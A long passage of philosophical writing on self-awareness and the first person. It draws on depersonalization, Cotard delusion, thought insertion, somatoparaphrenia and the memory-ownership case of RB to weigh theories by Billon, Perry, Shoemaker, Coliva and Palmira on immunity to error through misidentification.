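Some Cotard patients also avoid the word "I". A nineteenth-century patient known as Catherine X always called herself "the person of myself". When the psychiatrist Eugène Minkowski asked his patient L.M. who he was, L.M. answered that he was nothing at all. He said that this was not a man but that it could imitate a signature, and he made the gesture with his hand. Depersonalized patients rarely go this far, though some are tempted. One wrote on an internet forum that they would speak about themselves in the third person if it didn't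 sound so weird.

If the experiences are the same, something else has to explain why only some patients believe them. Two-factor theories add a fault in reasoning. A little evidence for such a fault comes from a Cotard patient who tended to attribute bad events to themselves rather than to other people or circumstances. The philosopher Philip Gerrans defends a one-stage explanation, on which the strange experience is enough to produce the delusion. As Billon points out, this means that the experience of Cotard patients must differ from that of depersonalized patients, perhaps by being more severe. In that case, Cotard patients' reports about themselves are a less reliable guide to what depersonalized patients feel.

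### Sweat and heartbeats

A patient who complains of feeling nothing might have a body that no longer responds to events, or she might not feel its responses. To investigate this, Sierra, Senior and colleagues (2002), in *Autonomic Response in Depersonalization Disorder*, measured skin conductance, as Romano and colleagues did with the approaching needle. They showed unpleasant, pleasant and neutral pictures to 15 patients, 15 healthy people and 11 people with anxiety disorders. The average response to an unpleasant picture was 0.017 microsiemens in the patients, 0.074 in the healthy people and 0.103 in the anxious people.

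All three groups responded about equally when an experimenter clapped without warning or asked them to take a deep breath, so the patients were able to sweat normally. The patients also gave the unpleasant pictures similar ratings for unpleasantness to those the other groups gave. But when asked how much the pictures stirred them, they answered 3.2 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.8 and 7.4 in the other groups. They apparently knew what the pictures were like without being moved by them.

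The unpleasant pictures were also the most emotionally arousing. When Sierra and colleagues compared two unpleasant pictures with two equally arousing pleasant ones, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The patients may therefore respond less to anything arousing, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

Later experiments complicate the result. *Autonomic response in the perception of disgust and happiness in depersonalization disorder* reports that 16 patients had weaker autonomic responses to happy and disgusted faces than anxious people did. Michal, Koechel and colleagues (2013), in *Depersonalization Disorder*, point out that these patients did not differ significantly from healthy people. In their own experiment, 22 depersonalized patients and 15 other psychiatric patients listened to emotional sounds with their eyes closed. The depersonalized patients had stronger skin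 responses than the other patients but rated the unpleasant sounds as more neutral.

The choice of comparison group probably explains part of this disagreement. The other psychiatric patients were as depressed and anxious as the depersonalized ones and had unusually weak skin responses, so the depersonalized patients' "stronger" responses may have been roughly normal. Michal and colleagues also suggest that people can look away from a picture more easily than they can stop hearing a sound.

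Other studies suggest that patients have difficulty regulating their responses. *Skin conductance and memory fragmentation* (2010) describes an experiment in which 14 patients and 14 healthy people watched an upsetting film clip. The patients' skin conductance peaked at a similar level to the healthy group's, but it was higher before the clip and didn't come back down afterwards. In *Preliminary physiological evidence for impaired emotion regulation in depersonalization disorder*, Monde, Ketay and colleagues found that patients were better than healthy people at suppressing their emotions but not at strengthening them, judging by their heart rates.

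*The depersonalized brain* reports a study of 90 people in which those with weaker skin responses to a simulated threat to their own body tended to have more experiences like depersonalization. These weaker responses resemble the weak response to a needle in somatoparaphrenia, but without a delusion about whose body it is.

The most direct test of whether patients can sense their own bodies uses the heartbeat. Michal and colleagues asked 24 patients and 26 healthy people to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, patients averaged 0.69 and healthy people 0.71. Patients were also not significantly worse at judging whether a series of tones was in time with their heart, and those with more severe depersonalization were no less accurate. Both groups reported about equally clear awareness of body parts such as their toes and eyelids.

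The study could have missed a modest difference because its groups were small, and nearly half the patients were taking antidepressants. *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* reports the opposite result in a single patient, who was worse than healthy people at detecting his heartbeat. But even if patients do have a small deficit on average, it could hardly explain why they feel so detached from their bodies.

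### Emotion and prediction

Sierra and colleagues used the pictures to test a model in which part of the prefrontal cortex inhibits the amygdala and other areas involved in emotion. In an emergency, this would keep a person alert without letting fear overwhelm her. In depersonalization, the inhibition would persist, and her perceptions and thoughts would lose their usual emotional colouring. On an affective account of mineness, this colouring is part of what makes a hand or a thought feel like one's own. The usual explanation of the Capgras delusion also relies on a missing emotional response.

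The experiment with sounds creates a problem for the simplest version of this account. The other psychiatric patients responded weakly to emotional sounds, yet their average score on the Cambridge scale was 27, compared with 182 for the depersonalized patients. A weak bodily response is therefore not enough to make someone feel detached from herself. Michal and colleagues think that the depersonalized patients' bodies did respond, but that their conscious evaluation of the sounds had become disconnected from the response.

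A loss of emotion might take away the feeling that an experience is one's own, but Billon also notes that a person might equally feel little emotion because her experiences no longer seem to be hers.

Predictive accounts suggest another way a signal could arrive without having its usual effect. As in the predictive account of thought insertion, a signal's influence depends on how precise the brain takes it to be. If the brain treated signals from the heart and other organs as imprecise, they could arrive intact but do little to make the body feel present.

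*Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder* describes a possible way to measure how much weight the brain gives to signals from the heart. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a small electrical response from the brain about 200 to 500 milliseconds after each heartbeat. The response grows when people pay attention to their heart, which researchers interpret as a sign that the brain is giving the signal more weight. If depersonalized patients give the signal too little weight, their response should grow less. This would be a better test than asking people to count their heartbeats, because they can guess the number from their expected heart rate.

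Even with a clear result, a predictive account would have to explain why weak signals from the body would affect a person's sense of who is having them. A dental injection can make a lip feel strange, but it doesn't usually make people feel like outside observers of themselves.

### Billon's argument for acquaintance with oneself

Billon uses these patients to choose between theories of what he calls basic self-awareness, which people express whenever they use "I" in the ordinary way and understand it. The theories differ on what this awareness depends on, so each predicts a different breakdown in someone who has lost it.

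| Theory | What basic self-awareness depends on | What should fail in the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal rationality (David Kaplan) | Mastery of the rule that "I" refers to whoever uses it | Their grasp of the rule |
| Critical rationality (perhaps Tyler Burge) | The ability to treat one's beliefs as commitments and revise them | Their ability to assess beliefs |
| Sensory (Gareth Evans) | The abilities that let a person sense, move and keep track of her body | Those abilities |
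| Humean (Robert Howell) | Acquaintance with one's mental states, and the thought of oneself as their subject | Their awareness of mental states |
| Cartesian (Billon) | Acquaintance with oneself through introspection | That acquaintance |

Billon uses "acquaintance" to mean a relation that makes someone aware of a thing without their having to describe it. The Cartesian theory doesn't require an immaterial soul, because the self is just whatever "I" refers to. Billon argues by inference to the best explanation and accepts that later evidence could overturn his conclusion.

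Billon begins with patients' reluctance to say "I". People normally feel entitled to use a concept of something because they are aware of that thing, as someone who sees a tomato feels entitled to call it red. Severely depersonalized patients don't clearly feel entitled to use "I", so he infers that their awareness of themselves is impaired, though not absent. He compares them to a man with blindsight, who correctly answers questions about what is in front of him but feels that he is guessing, and whose visual awareness nobody would call intact.

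This step is open to doubt. A man with blindsight usually has to be asked before he will guess, whereas the boy whom Janet described said straight away that he felt the prick. People can also lose confidence in something they are aware of, as someone with obsessive doubts may remember locking the door and still go back to check. Billon himself says that depersonalized patients avoid "I" only rarely and sporadically.

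Billon has a better case that the patients are rational. One patient explained that she used to say "we" because her deliberations felt like those of "a public body or corporation". This makes sense only if she knows that "I" is for a single thinker. Patients with depersonalization also continually resist taking their strange impressions at face value, which requires the critical ability that the second theory describes. Billon knows of only three studies that tested their thinking. One found no difference between them and anxious or depressed patients. The other two found normal intelligence, memory and attention, apart from slight difficulties when a task overloaded perception.

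A follower of Kaplan could accept all of this and use it to argue against Billon. If mastering the rule for "I" is enough for basic self-awareness, and the patients have mastered it, then their basic self-awareness is intact and they have lost something else. Billon can reject this reply only if he is right that a person who doesn't feel entitled to use "I" is less aware of herself.

Billon argues against the sensory theory by citing a 1965 experiment in which 20 depersonalized patients perceived and controlled their bodies as well as matched healthy people. The heartbeat study also supports his argument. A sensory theorist could answer that the relevant factor is how the body feels from the inside, which patients complain about more than almost anything else. But their thoughts feel foreign too, which is hard to explain if only their experience of their bodies is abnormal.

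The Humean theory is harder to rule out. The patients readily notice and describe their mental states, so they seem to have the acquaintance that Howell's theory requires. Billon argues that they have lost mineness, which he defines as the feature of an experience that makes a person experience herself as its owner. Losing it therefore means losing an experience of herself. David Hume looked into his own mind and found no experience of himself. Billon thinks that people overlook this experience because it normally accompanies every conscious state, and that only patients who lose it can notice the difference.

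Gennaro's point about breathing applies here too, since noticing a change doesn't show that a feeling was there before. Billon could reply that his patients insist something is missing. But the man with the Capgras delusion is also missing something, and it is a response to his wife, not an experience of something besides her. The patients' surroundings also seem unreal to them, which suggests a more general loss. Billon might say that a patient's experiences of the street no longer feel like hers, but a loss of emotional colouring would explain the unreality at least as well.

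Most people find it impossible to doubt that they exist. Billon cites a depersonalized patient who got stuck on Descartes's argument. The patient reasoned that he could hear, so he was thinking, so he existed, but then he asked himself whether he was sure that he was thinking. Billon concludes that people's certainty about their own existence comes from mineness and not just from seeing that the argument is valid. The case suggests that understanding the argument isn't enough to make a person feel certain, but that feeling could depend on an emotional response rather than on acquaintance with a self.

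### The self-file without the feeling

Billon leaves Perry's theory aside because he doesn't have time to discuss it properly. He also isn't sure that it competes with the other theories, since Perry distinguishes thoughts that merely concern the thinker from thoughts that refer to the thinker. But Billon believes that some of his arguments against the sensory theory also threaten accounts like Perry's. The argument against Perry's self-notion would be that a depersonalized patient has a working self-file but impaired basic self-awareness, so basic self-awareness must require more than a working self-file.

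The self-file still seems to work in most respects. When Janet's patient felt the prick, he reported it with "I" and "me" before he had time to reflect. Janet dismissed this as a habit of speech unrelated to real self-awareness, but such a habit is close to what Perry means by a self-notion. The patient who went into a shop for proof that he was himself knew whose identity was in doubt and which body to move to get there. Even L.M., who called himself "it", used his own hand to show what "it" could do.

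But some of the file's normal effects are missing. Elwood's hunger made him reach for the tray, but a depersonalized patient may feel her hunger only faintly. Another patient in Billon's paper, whom his doctors called M. X, knew that he was M. X and reasoned that he ought to be able to feel sad or moved by things. He had the right information in the right file, but it didn't affect him as it should have. These patients have either a weakened channel or a weakened link between the file and their emotions, and Perry's theory can describe both.

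The patients' doubts are harder for Perry to explain, because his account has no step at which a person could ask whether what she notices from the inside is hers. One of Billon's patients was out walking, knew that someone was walking, and wondered, "Is it me who is walking?" He had to make a great effort to realize that the movements were his. He was getting the information in the way people normally learn about themselves, and on Perry's account that should have left him in no doubt that he was the one walking.

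A defender of Perry could say that the feeling of mineness is not part of the self-file and that depersonalization is a disorder of emotion. This would explain why patients still say "I" and look after themselves, but not why they keep checking whether they are the ones walking or talking. If the feeling normally prevents such doubts, it has a function that Perry's account leaves out. He could add it without giving up his approach, by saying that information from the inside usually comes with a signal that makes checking unnecessary.

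Billon would probably object that this describes only what mineness does, not what it is like. Patients' reports can't settle that disagreement, because when a patient notices that a feeling is gone and complains about it, its loss has already affected what she says and does.

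## Whether these cases are errors about who has the thought or sensation

One of Billon's depersonalized patients knew that somebody was walking and wondered whether it was him. In the *Blue Book*, Ludwig Wittgenstein says it would be nonsensical to ask a question of this kind about pain, such as asking someone with toothache whether he is sure that *he* is the one who has it. The man may be wrong to call it toothache, since the pain could be in his gum, but he can't have mistaken someone else's pain for his own.

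If Wittgenstein is right, some judgements about oneself cannot be wrong about whom they concern. People who deny that a thought or a sensation of touch is their own seem to make this mistake. Self-file theories suggest that the mistake is impossible, so a real case would be evidence against these theories.

### "I" as subject and "I" as object

In Wittgenstein's terms, "I have toothache" uses "I" as subject, whereas "I have a bump on my forehead" uses it as object. Someone could say she has a bump on her forehead because she has mistaken a stranger's reflection in a shop window for her own. Wittgenstein also imagines a man who feels pain in his arm after an accident, sees his neighbour's broken arm beside him and takes it for his own.

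The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker turned this into a definition in 1968. A statement "*a* is F" is open to error through misidentification if a speaker can know that some particular thing is F but wrongly assert "*a* is F" because, and only because, she mistakes that thing for *a*. If this cannot happen, the statement is immune to error through misidentification.

Immunity depends on how the speaker knows what she says. Coliva and Palmira (2024), in *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, give the example of someone who judges that her legs are crossed. If she judges by looking in a mirror, the legs may be somebody else's. If she judges by feeling the position of her legs, she isn't wrong about whose legs they are, though she may be wrong that they are crossed, because one calf could just be brushing against the other knee.

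If a file takes in information about only one person, the judgements it produces should be immune to error about who that person is. Ismael, in *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media*, explains why by comparing telephone directories. The Tucson directory leaves out the area code because every number in it is a Tucson number. Someone who copies a number into the national directory has to add the code, but she doesn't have to find out which code it is. Similarly, a pain in experience isn't labelled with a subject, because experience only contains one person's pains. Thought, like the national directory, covers many people, so it needs a name or an "I" to tell them apart.

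Ismael distinguishes two steps. The first goes from feeling pain to "I am in pain". The second goes from there to "Jenann Ismael is in pain", which puts the pain into her "mental folder" on Jenann Ismael. Only the second step can be wrong about who is in pain, for example if she has amnesia. Elwood Fritchey can conclude "I am hungry", but not "Elwood Fritchey is hungry". Recanati's "reflection", which goes from feeling the position of one's legs to "my legs are crossed", is the same kind of step as Ismael's first.

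The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew from immunity the more radical conclusion that "I" doesn't refer to anything. She held that a word can refer only through some means of identifying its object, and that any such means could identify the wrong one, but someone who thinks "I have toothache" can't make that mistake. A self-file theorist can deny that reference requires a means of identification. Recanati's files refer through a relation to an object, so the self-file doesn't have to identify its owner to be about her.

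### How far the immunity extends

Ben, who feels full when Ann eats, judges falsely that he is full. Shoemaker would probably have called this a misidentification. He discussed imaginary people whose apparent memories come from someone else's past, and concluded that judgements from memory are immune to this error only *de facto*, meaning that it doesn't arise in our world but could in another. Gareth Evans disagreed. On his view, Ben's judgement is false but isn't a misidentification, because Ben doesn't notice that somebody is full and then identify that person as himself.

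In *Thinking about the body as subject*, Morgan (2018) sides with Evans, arguing that judgements about one's body can be immune in every sense anyone has defined so far. Coliva offers a compromise by distinguishing the grounds of a judgement from what the person making it takes for granted. Ben's only ground is the feeling, but he takes for granted that the stomach he feels is his, which is false. She thinks that when people make introspective judgements, they either take no such identity for granted or rely on one that can't be false, such as "I am the thinker of this thought". These judgements would then be *logically* immune, meaning immune in every possible situation.

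A channel that "normally", in Perry's word, informs a person about herself gives her only *de facto* immunity. When Perry wonders whether introspection also needs the qualification "normally", he is in effect asking whether introspective judgements have logical immunity.

### Which animal is the skunk?

James Pryor argued in 1999 that there are two kinds of misidentification. In one, which he calls *de re*, a person knows something about a particular object and mistakes that object for another. For example, a zoo visitor who sees Tommy Tiger swishing his tail may mistake him for Tony and judge that Tony is swishing his tail.

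Pryor illustrates the other kind with a man who smells skunk in his garden and sees several animals there, none of them striped. The man believes that some skunks have no stripes, and after going closer and sniffing, he decides that the smallest animal is a skunk. He is wrong, although there are skunks elsewhere in the garden. The visitor to the zoo knows of a particular animal that it has the property in question, but this man knows from the smell only that there is a skunk nearby, and he is mistaken about which animal it is. Pryor calls this "which-misidentification".

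Palmira's *Immunity, Thought Insertion, and The First-Person Concept* gives a version of the story in which the man's belief about stripeless skunks comes from his friend Gustav. If he learns that Gustav is unreliable about what animals look like, he loses his reason for picking out the smallest animal as the skunk, but he still has good reason to think that there is a skunk nearby. The case meets Pryor's test, under which a judgement "*a* is F" is open to which-misidentification if some discovery could undermine the grounds for it while leaving them intact as grounds for "something is F".

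Coliva doubts that this is a separate kind of mistake. She says the man does have one animal in mind, whichever one is causing the smell, and wrongly identifies it with the one he sees. Morgan accepts the distinction but thinks Pryor's test would make immunity the same thing as infallibility. Even if these objections are right, the skunk example is a useful model for thought insertion, because some patients believe that somebody else produced a thought but have nobody in particular in mind.

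Misidentification doesn't always lead to error. In an example from McGlynn (2021), someone mistakes a lookalike for Lisa and judges that Lisa sees a barn. The real Lisa happens to be looking at a barn too, so the judgement is true even though it relies on a mistaken identification. This helps to explain why philosophers care about immunity. Salje (2016) points out in *The Subjective Perspective in Introspection* that being safe from one odd sort of mistake isn't very interesting in itself. Immunity interests philosophers because immune judgements apparently don't involve identifying anyone, so they must come from a way of knowing that presents a person to herself *as* herself.

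### Campbell's challenge

When someone judges "I see a comet", Campbell says, she doesn't first find out who is seeing something and then what it is, so she can go wrong only about what she sees. In 1999 he argued that thought insertion might be an exception. A patient with inserted thoughts, he writes in a passage that Champagne (2011) quotes in *Can “I” prevent you from entering my mind?*, "is right about which thoughts they are, but wrong about whose thoughts they are".

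Coliva (2002), in *Thought insertion and immunity to error through misidentification*, replies that this is not a counterexample. If Ann could be introspectively aware of Ben's pain, she would be feeling pain, and it would be her own, even if something in Ben had caused it. By contrast, if crossed wiring let Ann feel the position of Ben's legs, they would still be his. Coliva argues that we have no idea of what makes a mental state someone's own apart from that person's introspective awareness of it, so the patient can't be introspectively aware of someone else's thought.

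Coliva thinks this also explains why we regard the patient as ill. If the patient had merely mixed up two possible owners, we could correct her, as we would someone who had picked up the wrong coat. Coliva instead describes the patient as still owning the thought but having lost the sense of having produced it.

Coliva's argument works only if introspection isn't a kind of perception. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that a person's introspection could be wired to somebody else's impressions. If introspection were like looking, the person would then be observing impressions that belonged to someone else. Billon's imaginary screen inside the skull raises the same issue. Coliva could say that the screen's owner perceives it rather than introspects it, but then part of her conclusion comes from what she means by "introspection".

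Campbell could also accept most of what Coliva says. He agrees that the patient has the thought, but he distinguishes a thought's author from its recipient, so he can allow that the patient might be wrong only about who its author is. Coliva has shown, at most, that whoever is introspectively aware of a thought is its recipient.

Champagne goes further and argues that we can't realistically expect to find a clinical counterexample, because arguments like Descartes's don't rest on observations that a case could overturn. That may be right about who has a thought, but it is much less plausible about authorship, at least as Campbell understands it, since whether a person's long-standing beliefs and desires produced a thought is a question about causes.

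### Denying one's own and claiming another's

A quicker answer to Campbell uses a distinction that Salje borrows from Frédérique de Vignemont. A person makes a false positive error when she attributes to herself something that belongs to somebody else, and a false negative error when she fails to attribute to herself something that is hers. Salje takes immunity to rule out only false positives that result from misidentification. Mellor's patient disowns her own thought rather than claiming someone else's, so she isn't a counterexample.

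Palmira thinks this is too quick, because a denial can also be a mistake about who. Palmira uses an example from Ivan Hu, in which a visitor to Yellowstone judges that this place is not in the Rocky Mountains, and a friend tells him that it is. The example isn't very convincing, since the visitor seems to be wrong about where the park is, not about which place has some property. Perry's story of the messy shopper, which Palmira mentions for another purpose, is a better example. A man follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realizes that the bag is his own. If he had said before then, "Somebody is making a mess, but it isn't me", he would have been right that somebody was making a mess but wrong about who.

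Palmira is right that some false negatives are misidentifications. But the shopper's way of knowing could also have led to a false positive, because he might have taken another person's trail of sugar for his own. Nothing in the reports of thought insertion suggests that introspection ever leads people to take another person's thought for their own.

### Hu's patient and Palmira's three conditions

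In *The Epistemology of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, Hu (2017) argues that Campbell and Coliva wrongly focused on *de re* misidentification. He suggests that the patient could be more like the man with the skunk. As Palmira reports the case, a patient judges that she isn't the author of a thought and then learns that her illness has hallucinatory effects, which undermines her grounds for that judgment. But she can still report the thought and still believes that every thought has an author, so she has reason to judge that *somebody* produced it.

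Palmira sets out three conditions that such a case must meet. Applied to the thought "Kill God", they are:

1. *Same grounds.* What leads the patient to judge "I am not the author of this thought" must also be what supports "Somebody is the author of this thought".
2. *Same type of introspective grounds.* These grounds must be introspective impressions of the same type as those that lead anyone to say what she is thinking.
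3. *Epistemic independence.* She must be able to learn something that undermines the grounds for "I am not the author" but leaves them intact for "Somebody is".

The third condition requires that the new information weaken the patient's old grounds without supplying new ones. This excludes a simpler counterexample, which Palmira adapts from Joel Smith. A doctor tells the patient that she is in fact the author of the thought. She now has reason to believe that somebody is its author, but that reason comes from the doctor.

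Hu's patient gets past this obstacle only because she believes that thoughts have authors. If she didn't, hearing that her impressions are hallucinatory would cast equal doubt on whether anyone produced the thought. She might even agree with Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, who suggested that Descartes should have said "there is thinking", as we say "it is raining".

Palmira asks what role the belief plays. If it is one of the patient's grounds, then introspection alone doesn't support "Somebody is the author", and the case fails the first condition. If the patient merely takes the belief for granted, as most of us do the reliability of our senses, her grounds are purely introspective and the case seems to succeed.

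### Does the rejection depend on a theory of warrant?

Palmira's objection to the version in which the belief is taken for granted depends on how experience gives people warrant, or reason, to believe things. On a liberal view, which Pryor defends, seeing a hand gives me warrant to believe that there is a hand, as long as I have no reason to doubt that there is an external world. On a conservative view, which Crispin Wright defends, seeing the hand gives me warrant for that belief only if I already have warrant to trust that there is an external world. Wright thinks we have warrant to trust this by default, without evidence, and that looking at my hand therefore can't add to it.

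The same reasoning applies to thoughts:

- Here is a thought.
- If there is a thought here, it has an author.
- So this thought has an author.

On the conservative view, introspection can't support the conclusion, because the patient needed warrant for the assumption about authors before she could learn anything from introspection. "Somebody is the author" is warranted by default, while "I am not the author" rests on her impressions. Hu's case then fails, because the two judgements no longer have the same support. On the liberal view, this difficulty doesn't arise.

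Palmira argues only that a counterexample shouldn't presuppose one side of a separate dispute, not that the conservative view is true. Edmund Gettier's cases against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, for example, didn't require readers to accept a new theory of knowledge first. Coliva's own view of warrant, which lies between the liberal and conservative ones, also blocks Hu's case.

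This leaves immunity less secure than the word "rejection" suggests. Palmira concedes that if the liberal view is correct, the patient's denials do involve misidentification. Someone who already accepts that view has no reason to abandon it merely because other philosophers don't share it, and could treat Hu's case as a refutation of immunity. Others can treat the case as proof that immunity and the liberal view are incompatible. So Palmira's rejection does depend on a contested theory, because it requires the conservative view, or something like it, to remain a serious option.

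The second condition raises a problem unrelated to warrant. Palmira assumes that the patient can't tell the impressions behind her denials from those behind her correct judgements, but patients do distinguish their inserted thoughts from their other thoughts. If inserted thoughts feel different, as the woman in Hoerl's paper reports, no real patient meets the condition. Thought insertion would then not be a counterexample to immunity, but only because philosophers had limited immunity to impressions that don't feel alien.

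### Which thinker "I" refers to

Palmira also offers an explanation of immunity that doesn't rely on the conservative view. It begins with the familiar rule that "I" refers to the thinker of this thought. Thought insertion exposes an ambiguity in the rule, because "thinker" could mean the author or the recipient.

If "thinker" means the author of a thought, anyone who uses "I" competently should be ready to infer "I am *x*" from "*x* is the author of this thought", and the reverse. Frith's patient makes neither inference, attributing "Kill God" to Chris without concluding "I am Chris", and using "my" for the mind in which the thought occurs while denying having produced it. Because the patient seems to use these words competently, Palmira concludes that "thinker" does not mean the author. If it means the recipient, there is no conflict, because the patient accepts that the thought is occurring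 in their own mind. The full rule is therefore that "I" refers to the recipient of this introspected thought.

The author version, on which "I" refers to the author of the thought that contains it, may not fail so easily. The patient disowns the thought "Kill God" but also has a thought of their own, that "Kill God" comes from Chris. Nobody attributes this second thought to Chris, so the patient's use of "I" follows the rule. Palmira's argument works only if "this thought" refers to the disowned thought.

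An inserted thought that contains "I" would be a better test. The patient who attributed "I will now buy bananas" to someone in a supermarket presumably took that "I" to mean the shopper. Under Palmira's rule it refers to the patient because he received the thought, and under the author version it also refers to him because he in fact produced it. But his understanding of the word fits the author version better, since he takes "I" to refer to the person he regards as the author. Palmira could reply that the patient treats the sentence as a quotation, like an "I" in somebody else's letter. The case therefore weakens the claim that patients' use of "I" supports Palmira's rule, but it doesn't refute the rule.

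The recipient rule also depends on assumptions about conscious experience. To explain how "this" picks out the right thought, Palmira says that thinking a thought feels like something and that this feeling is part of the introspective impression of the thought, so the impression can't point to the wrong one. Palmira takes this idea from "acquaintance" theories of introspection, such as Brie Gertler's. These theories don't imply that people are always right about their experiences. Someone may be unable to tell, for example, whether a hen looks as if it has 47 speckles or 48. But Palmira thinks that what it is like to have a thought is simple enough to avoid this problem.

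Whether patients have an impression of the required sort is one of the main points in dispute about inserted thoughts. Billon denies that there is anything it is like to think such thoughts, and Patel denies that they occur. If either is right, the patient has no such impression, and "I" must get its reference in some other way. It could still refer to the thinker of the patient's own complaint, but it would then lack the link with the inserted thought that Palmira's argument depends on.

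If the rule holds, it explains immunity. Any introspective impression that warrants "Somebody is the recipient of this thought" also warrants "I am the recipient of this thought", because the impression helps determine whom "I" refers to. Authorship has no such connection with "I". Palmira infers that introspection never warrants "Somebody is the author of this thought", since it would have to do so for an entirely different reason. This inference seems too strong, because sight gives us information about both colour and distance, though in different ways.

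On Palmira's account, a patient who says "I am not the author of this thought" does refer to herself, but wrongly denies that she has the property of having produced the thought.

### Is FB wrong about who feels the touch?

Lane and Liang try to refute Shoemaker's principle with a case about touch rather than inserted thoughts. FB, who believed that her left hand was her niece's, felt a touch on it when the examiners had said they would touch her niece's hand. The principle implies that if FB is aware of the sensation, she cannot be wrong about whose it is. If she takes it to be her niece's, the principle is false. Lane and Liang wanted a clinician to ask FB whether she was sure that *she* was feeling it, which is almost the same question that Wittgenstein called nonsensical.

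They also appeal to the Body Swap Illusion, an experiment in which people come to feel as if another body were their own. *Somatoparaphrenia, the Body Swap Illusion, and Immunity to Error through Misidentification* (2016) replies that neither case meets the requirements for a counterexample to Shoemaker.

The simplest reply is that FB misidentifies only the hand, not the person who feels the touch. Wittgenstein accepted that the opposite mistake about an arm is possible, in his example of the man with the broken arm. FB was also blindfolded, so her judgement about the hand relied on her existing beliefs and what the examiners had just said, as well as on the touch. By Palmira's first condition, her judgement therefore can't show that introspection alone allows misidentification.

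The patients who reported feeling it when a pin pricked an examiner's hand come even closer to Wittgenstein's example. If such a patient says that someone has pricked *her* hand, she is claiming another person's hand as her own, which is a false positive. But this error depends on her seeing a hand and taking it for hers. If she does feel a prick, she is right that she is the one who feels it.

Lane and Liang could reply that FB might have attributed the feeling to her niece if anyone had asked. Even then, she would have been denying a sensation of her own rather than claiming one of her niece's, so Salje's version of immunity would still hold. But her answer would have been as clear a case as Campbell's of someone who is aware of a state from the inside and doesn't take it to be hers.

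### Immunity to one mistake but not to others

Shoemaker and Evans often describe immunity in stronger terms than Salje does. Shoemaker says that being aware of feeling pain is, tautologically, being aware that the pain is one's own. Evans says that there is "no gap" between finding out through bodily awareness that somebody's legs are crossed and finding out that one's own are. Salje calls this the constitutive version of immunity. It rules out false negatives, and she accepts that thought insertion refutes it.

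Evans thought it made no sense to say that someone's legs are crossed and then to ask "but is it I whose legs are crossed?" Billon's patient asked much the same thing about walking while on a walk, which is also hard to reconcile with Evans's view. He wasn't deluded, so irrationality doesn't explain his question as easily as it might explain a denial by Mellor's patient.

Salje recommends dropping the constitutive version. When somebody fails to recognize a state as hers, the cause could be self-deception, trauma, a drug or brain damage. The failure is evidence that something interfered on that occasion, but not that introspection involves identifying anyone. She considers the objection that healthy people might also identify themselves as the thinkers of their thoughts, but so reliably that nobody notices. She sees no reason to accept the objection's assumption that introspection works the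 same way in patients and healthy people.

But immunity then shows less than philosophers have usually supposed. Through introspection, a person is aware of herself as herself only if nothing interferes. She can have everything she needs to judge "I am thinking this" and still not make the judgement.

Perry's direct step from noticing some thinking to "I am thinking" needs more than this. He can keep his account by saying that information from the inside *normally* goes into the file as the person's own, but that something can block this step. "Normally" already allows for exceptions due to crossed wiring. It would also have to allow for interference after the information has arrived, and he still wouldn't have explained what interferes.

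The self-file's reference is much less affected. Mellor's patient, FB and the man on his walk all use "I" or "me" for themselves, even when they deny or doubt something about themselves. Nobody in these cases mistakes another person's thought or sensation for their own on the basis of introspection. Recanati can explain this without Palmira's recipient rule, because on his account the file's reference depends only on identity.

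Judgements about who produced a thought are not protected from error in the same way. Being aware of a thought may show that I have it, but it doesn't show whether my beliefs and desires produced it. The healthy students who partly credited a fake machine for the animal they thought of were unsure how far they had produced the thought themselves. If "I thought of a zebra" means that I produced the thought, it can be false even though "I" refers to the right person and a zebra did come to mind.

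## Whether self-representation has separable parts

In thought insertion, a person seems to be right that a thought occurred to her but wrong about whether she produced it. In somatoparaphrenia, a person can feel a touch in a hand without accepting the hand as her own. In depersonalization, a person can know that a hand is hers without feeling that it is. One possible explanation is that self-representation consists of parts and that each disorder damages a different one.

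All three disorders mainly concern what a person is thinking or feeling now. A man known as RB had a similar problem with his past.

### RB and the memories he did not own

In 2002 a car hit RB, a 43-year-old engineer, while he was cycling, and he injured his head. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, report that he had mild trouble with language and attention afterwards and remembered little of the days around the accident. He could recall the rest of his life at will, but he said that he did not "own" the memories.

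RB remembered being on a beach in New London with his family as a child, but the memory was like looking at "a photo of someone else's vacation". He could picture himself studying with friends in a lounge at MIT and had a sense of being there, yet it felt like imagining something his parents had told him about their own college days. The fact that he had a degree from MIT felt like his own, but his memories of being a student there did not.

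Only memories from before the accident were affected. RB owned his memories of everything since, knew what sort of person he was and could plan for the future. While he was learning to walk again, he didn't feel sad about what he had lost, because it wasn't "me" who once could walk. Ownership came back over about eight months, one memory at a time and in no order he could make out. He might own one memory but not another connected to it.

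The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that people can't remember an event without being convinced that they existed at the time. Klein and Nichols consider a psychological version of this claim, that people can't remember a scene from their past without experiencing it as their own, much as they can't help seeing the hollow inside of a mask as a protruding face. They take RB to be a counterexample. In their model, one component supplies the content of a memory and another adds a special concept of "I". They explain this concept with one of Perry's examples. If Hector learns that a bear is about to attack Hector, he won't do anything useful about it unless he also thinks "I am Hector".

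The model doesn't explain why RB owned his new memories. If the accident had broken a mechanism that adds "I" to memories in general, the new ones should have lacked it too. Klein and Nichols admit they can't explain this. The gradual recovery also suggests that the problem was in the old memories, or in how RB retrieved them, since repairing a general mechanism should have restored them all at about the same time.

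In *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, Roache doubts that RB's memories were normal apart from a missing sense of ownership. RB said they felt like imagining, so they may not have felt like memories at all. When he said the beach scene "was not my memory", he could have been stressing "my" or "memory". On her reading, his experience may have gained something abnormal and lost nothing. She also argues that a few abnormal months after 43 years of ordinary remembering can't show that memory could work without mineness all the time.

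Klein (2016), in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, replies with more of RB's remarks. RB compared remembering to watching "a movie about me that I didn't make". Klein thinks that Roache would have to accept that a lifetime of imaginings turned into memories within months, which no neurologist has ever seen. This misses Roache's point, because she agrees that they were memories all along and claims only that they felt like something else. Klein also has to explain why the way they felt changed within months.

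The additional quotations also make RB harder to classify. In one, he says his memories feel like facts he knows, such as the fact that Washington was the first president, but elsewhere he insists he is remembering "scenes, not facts".

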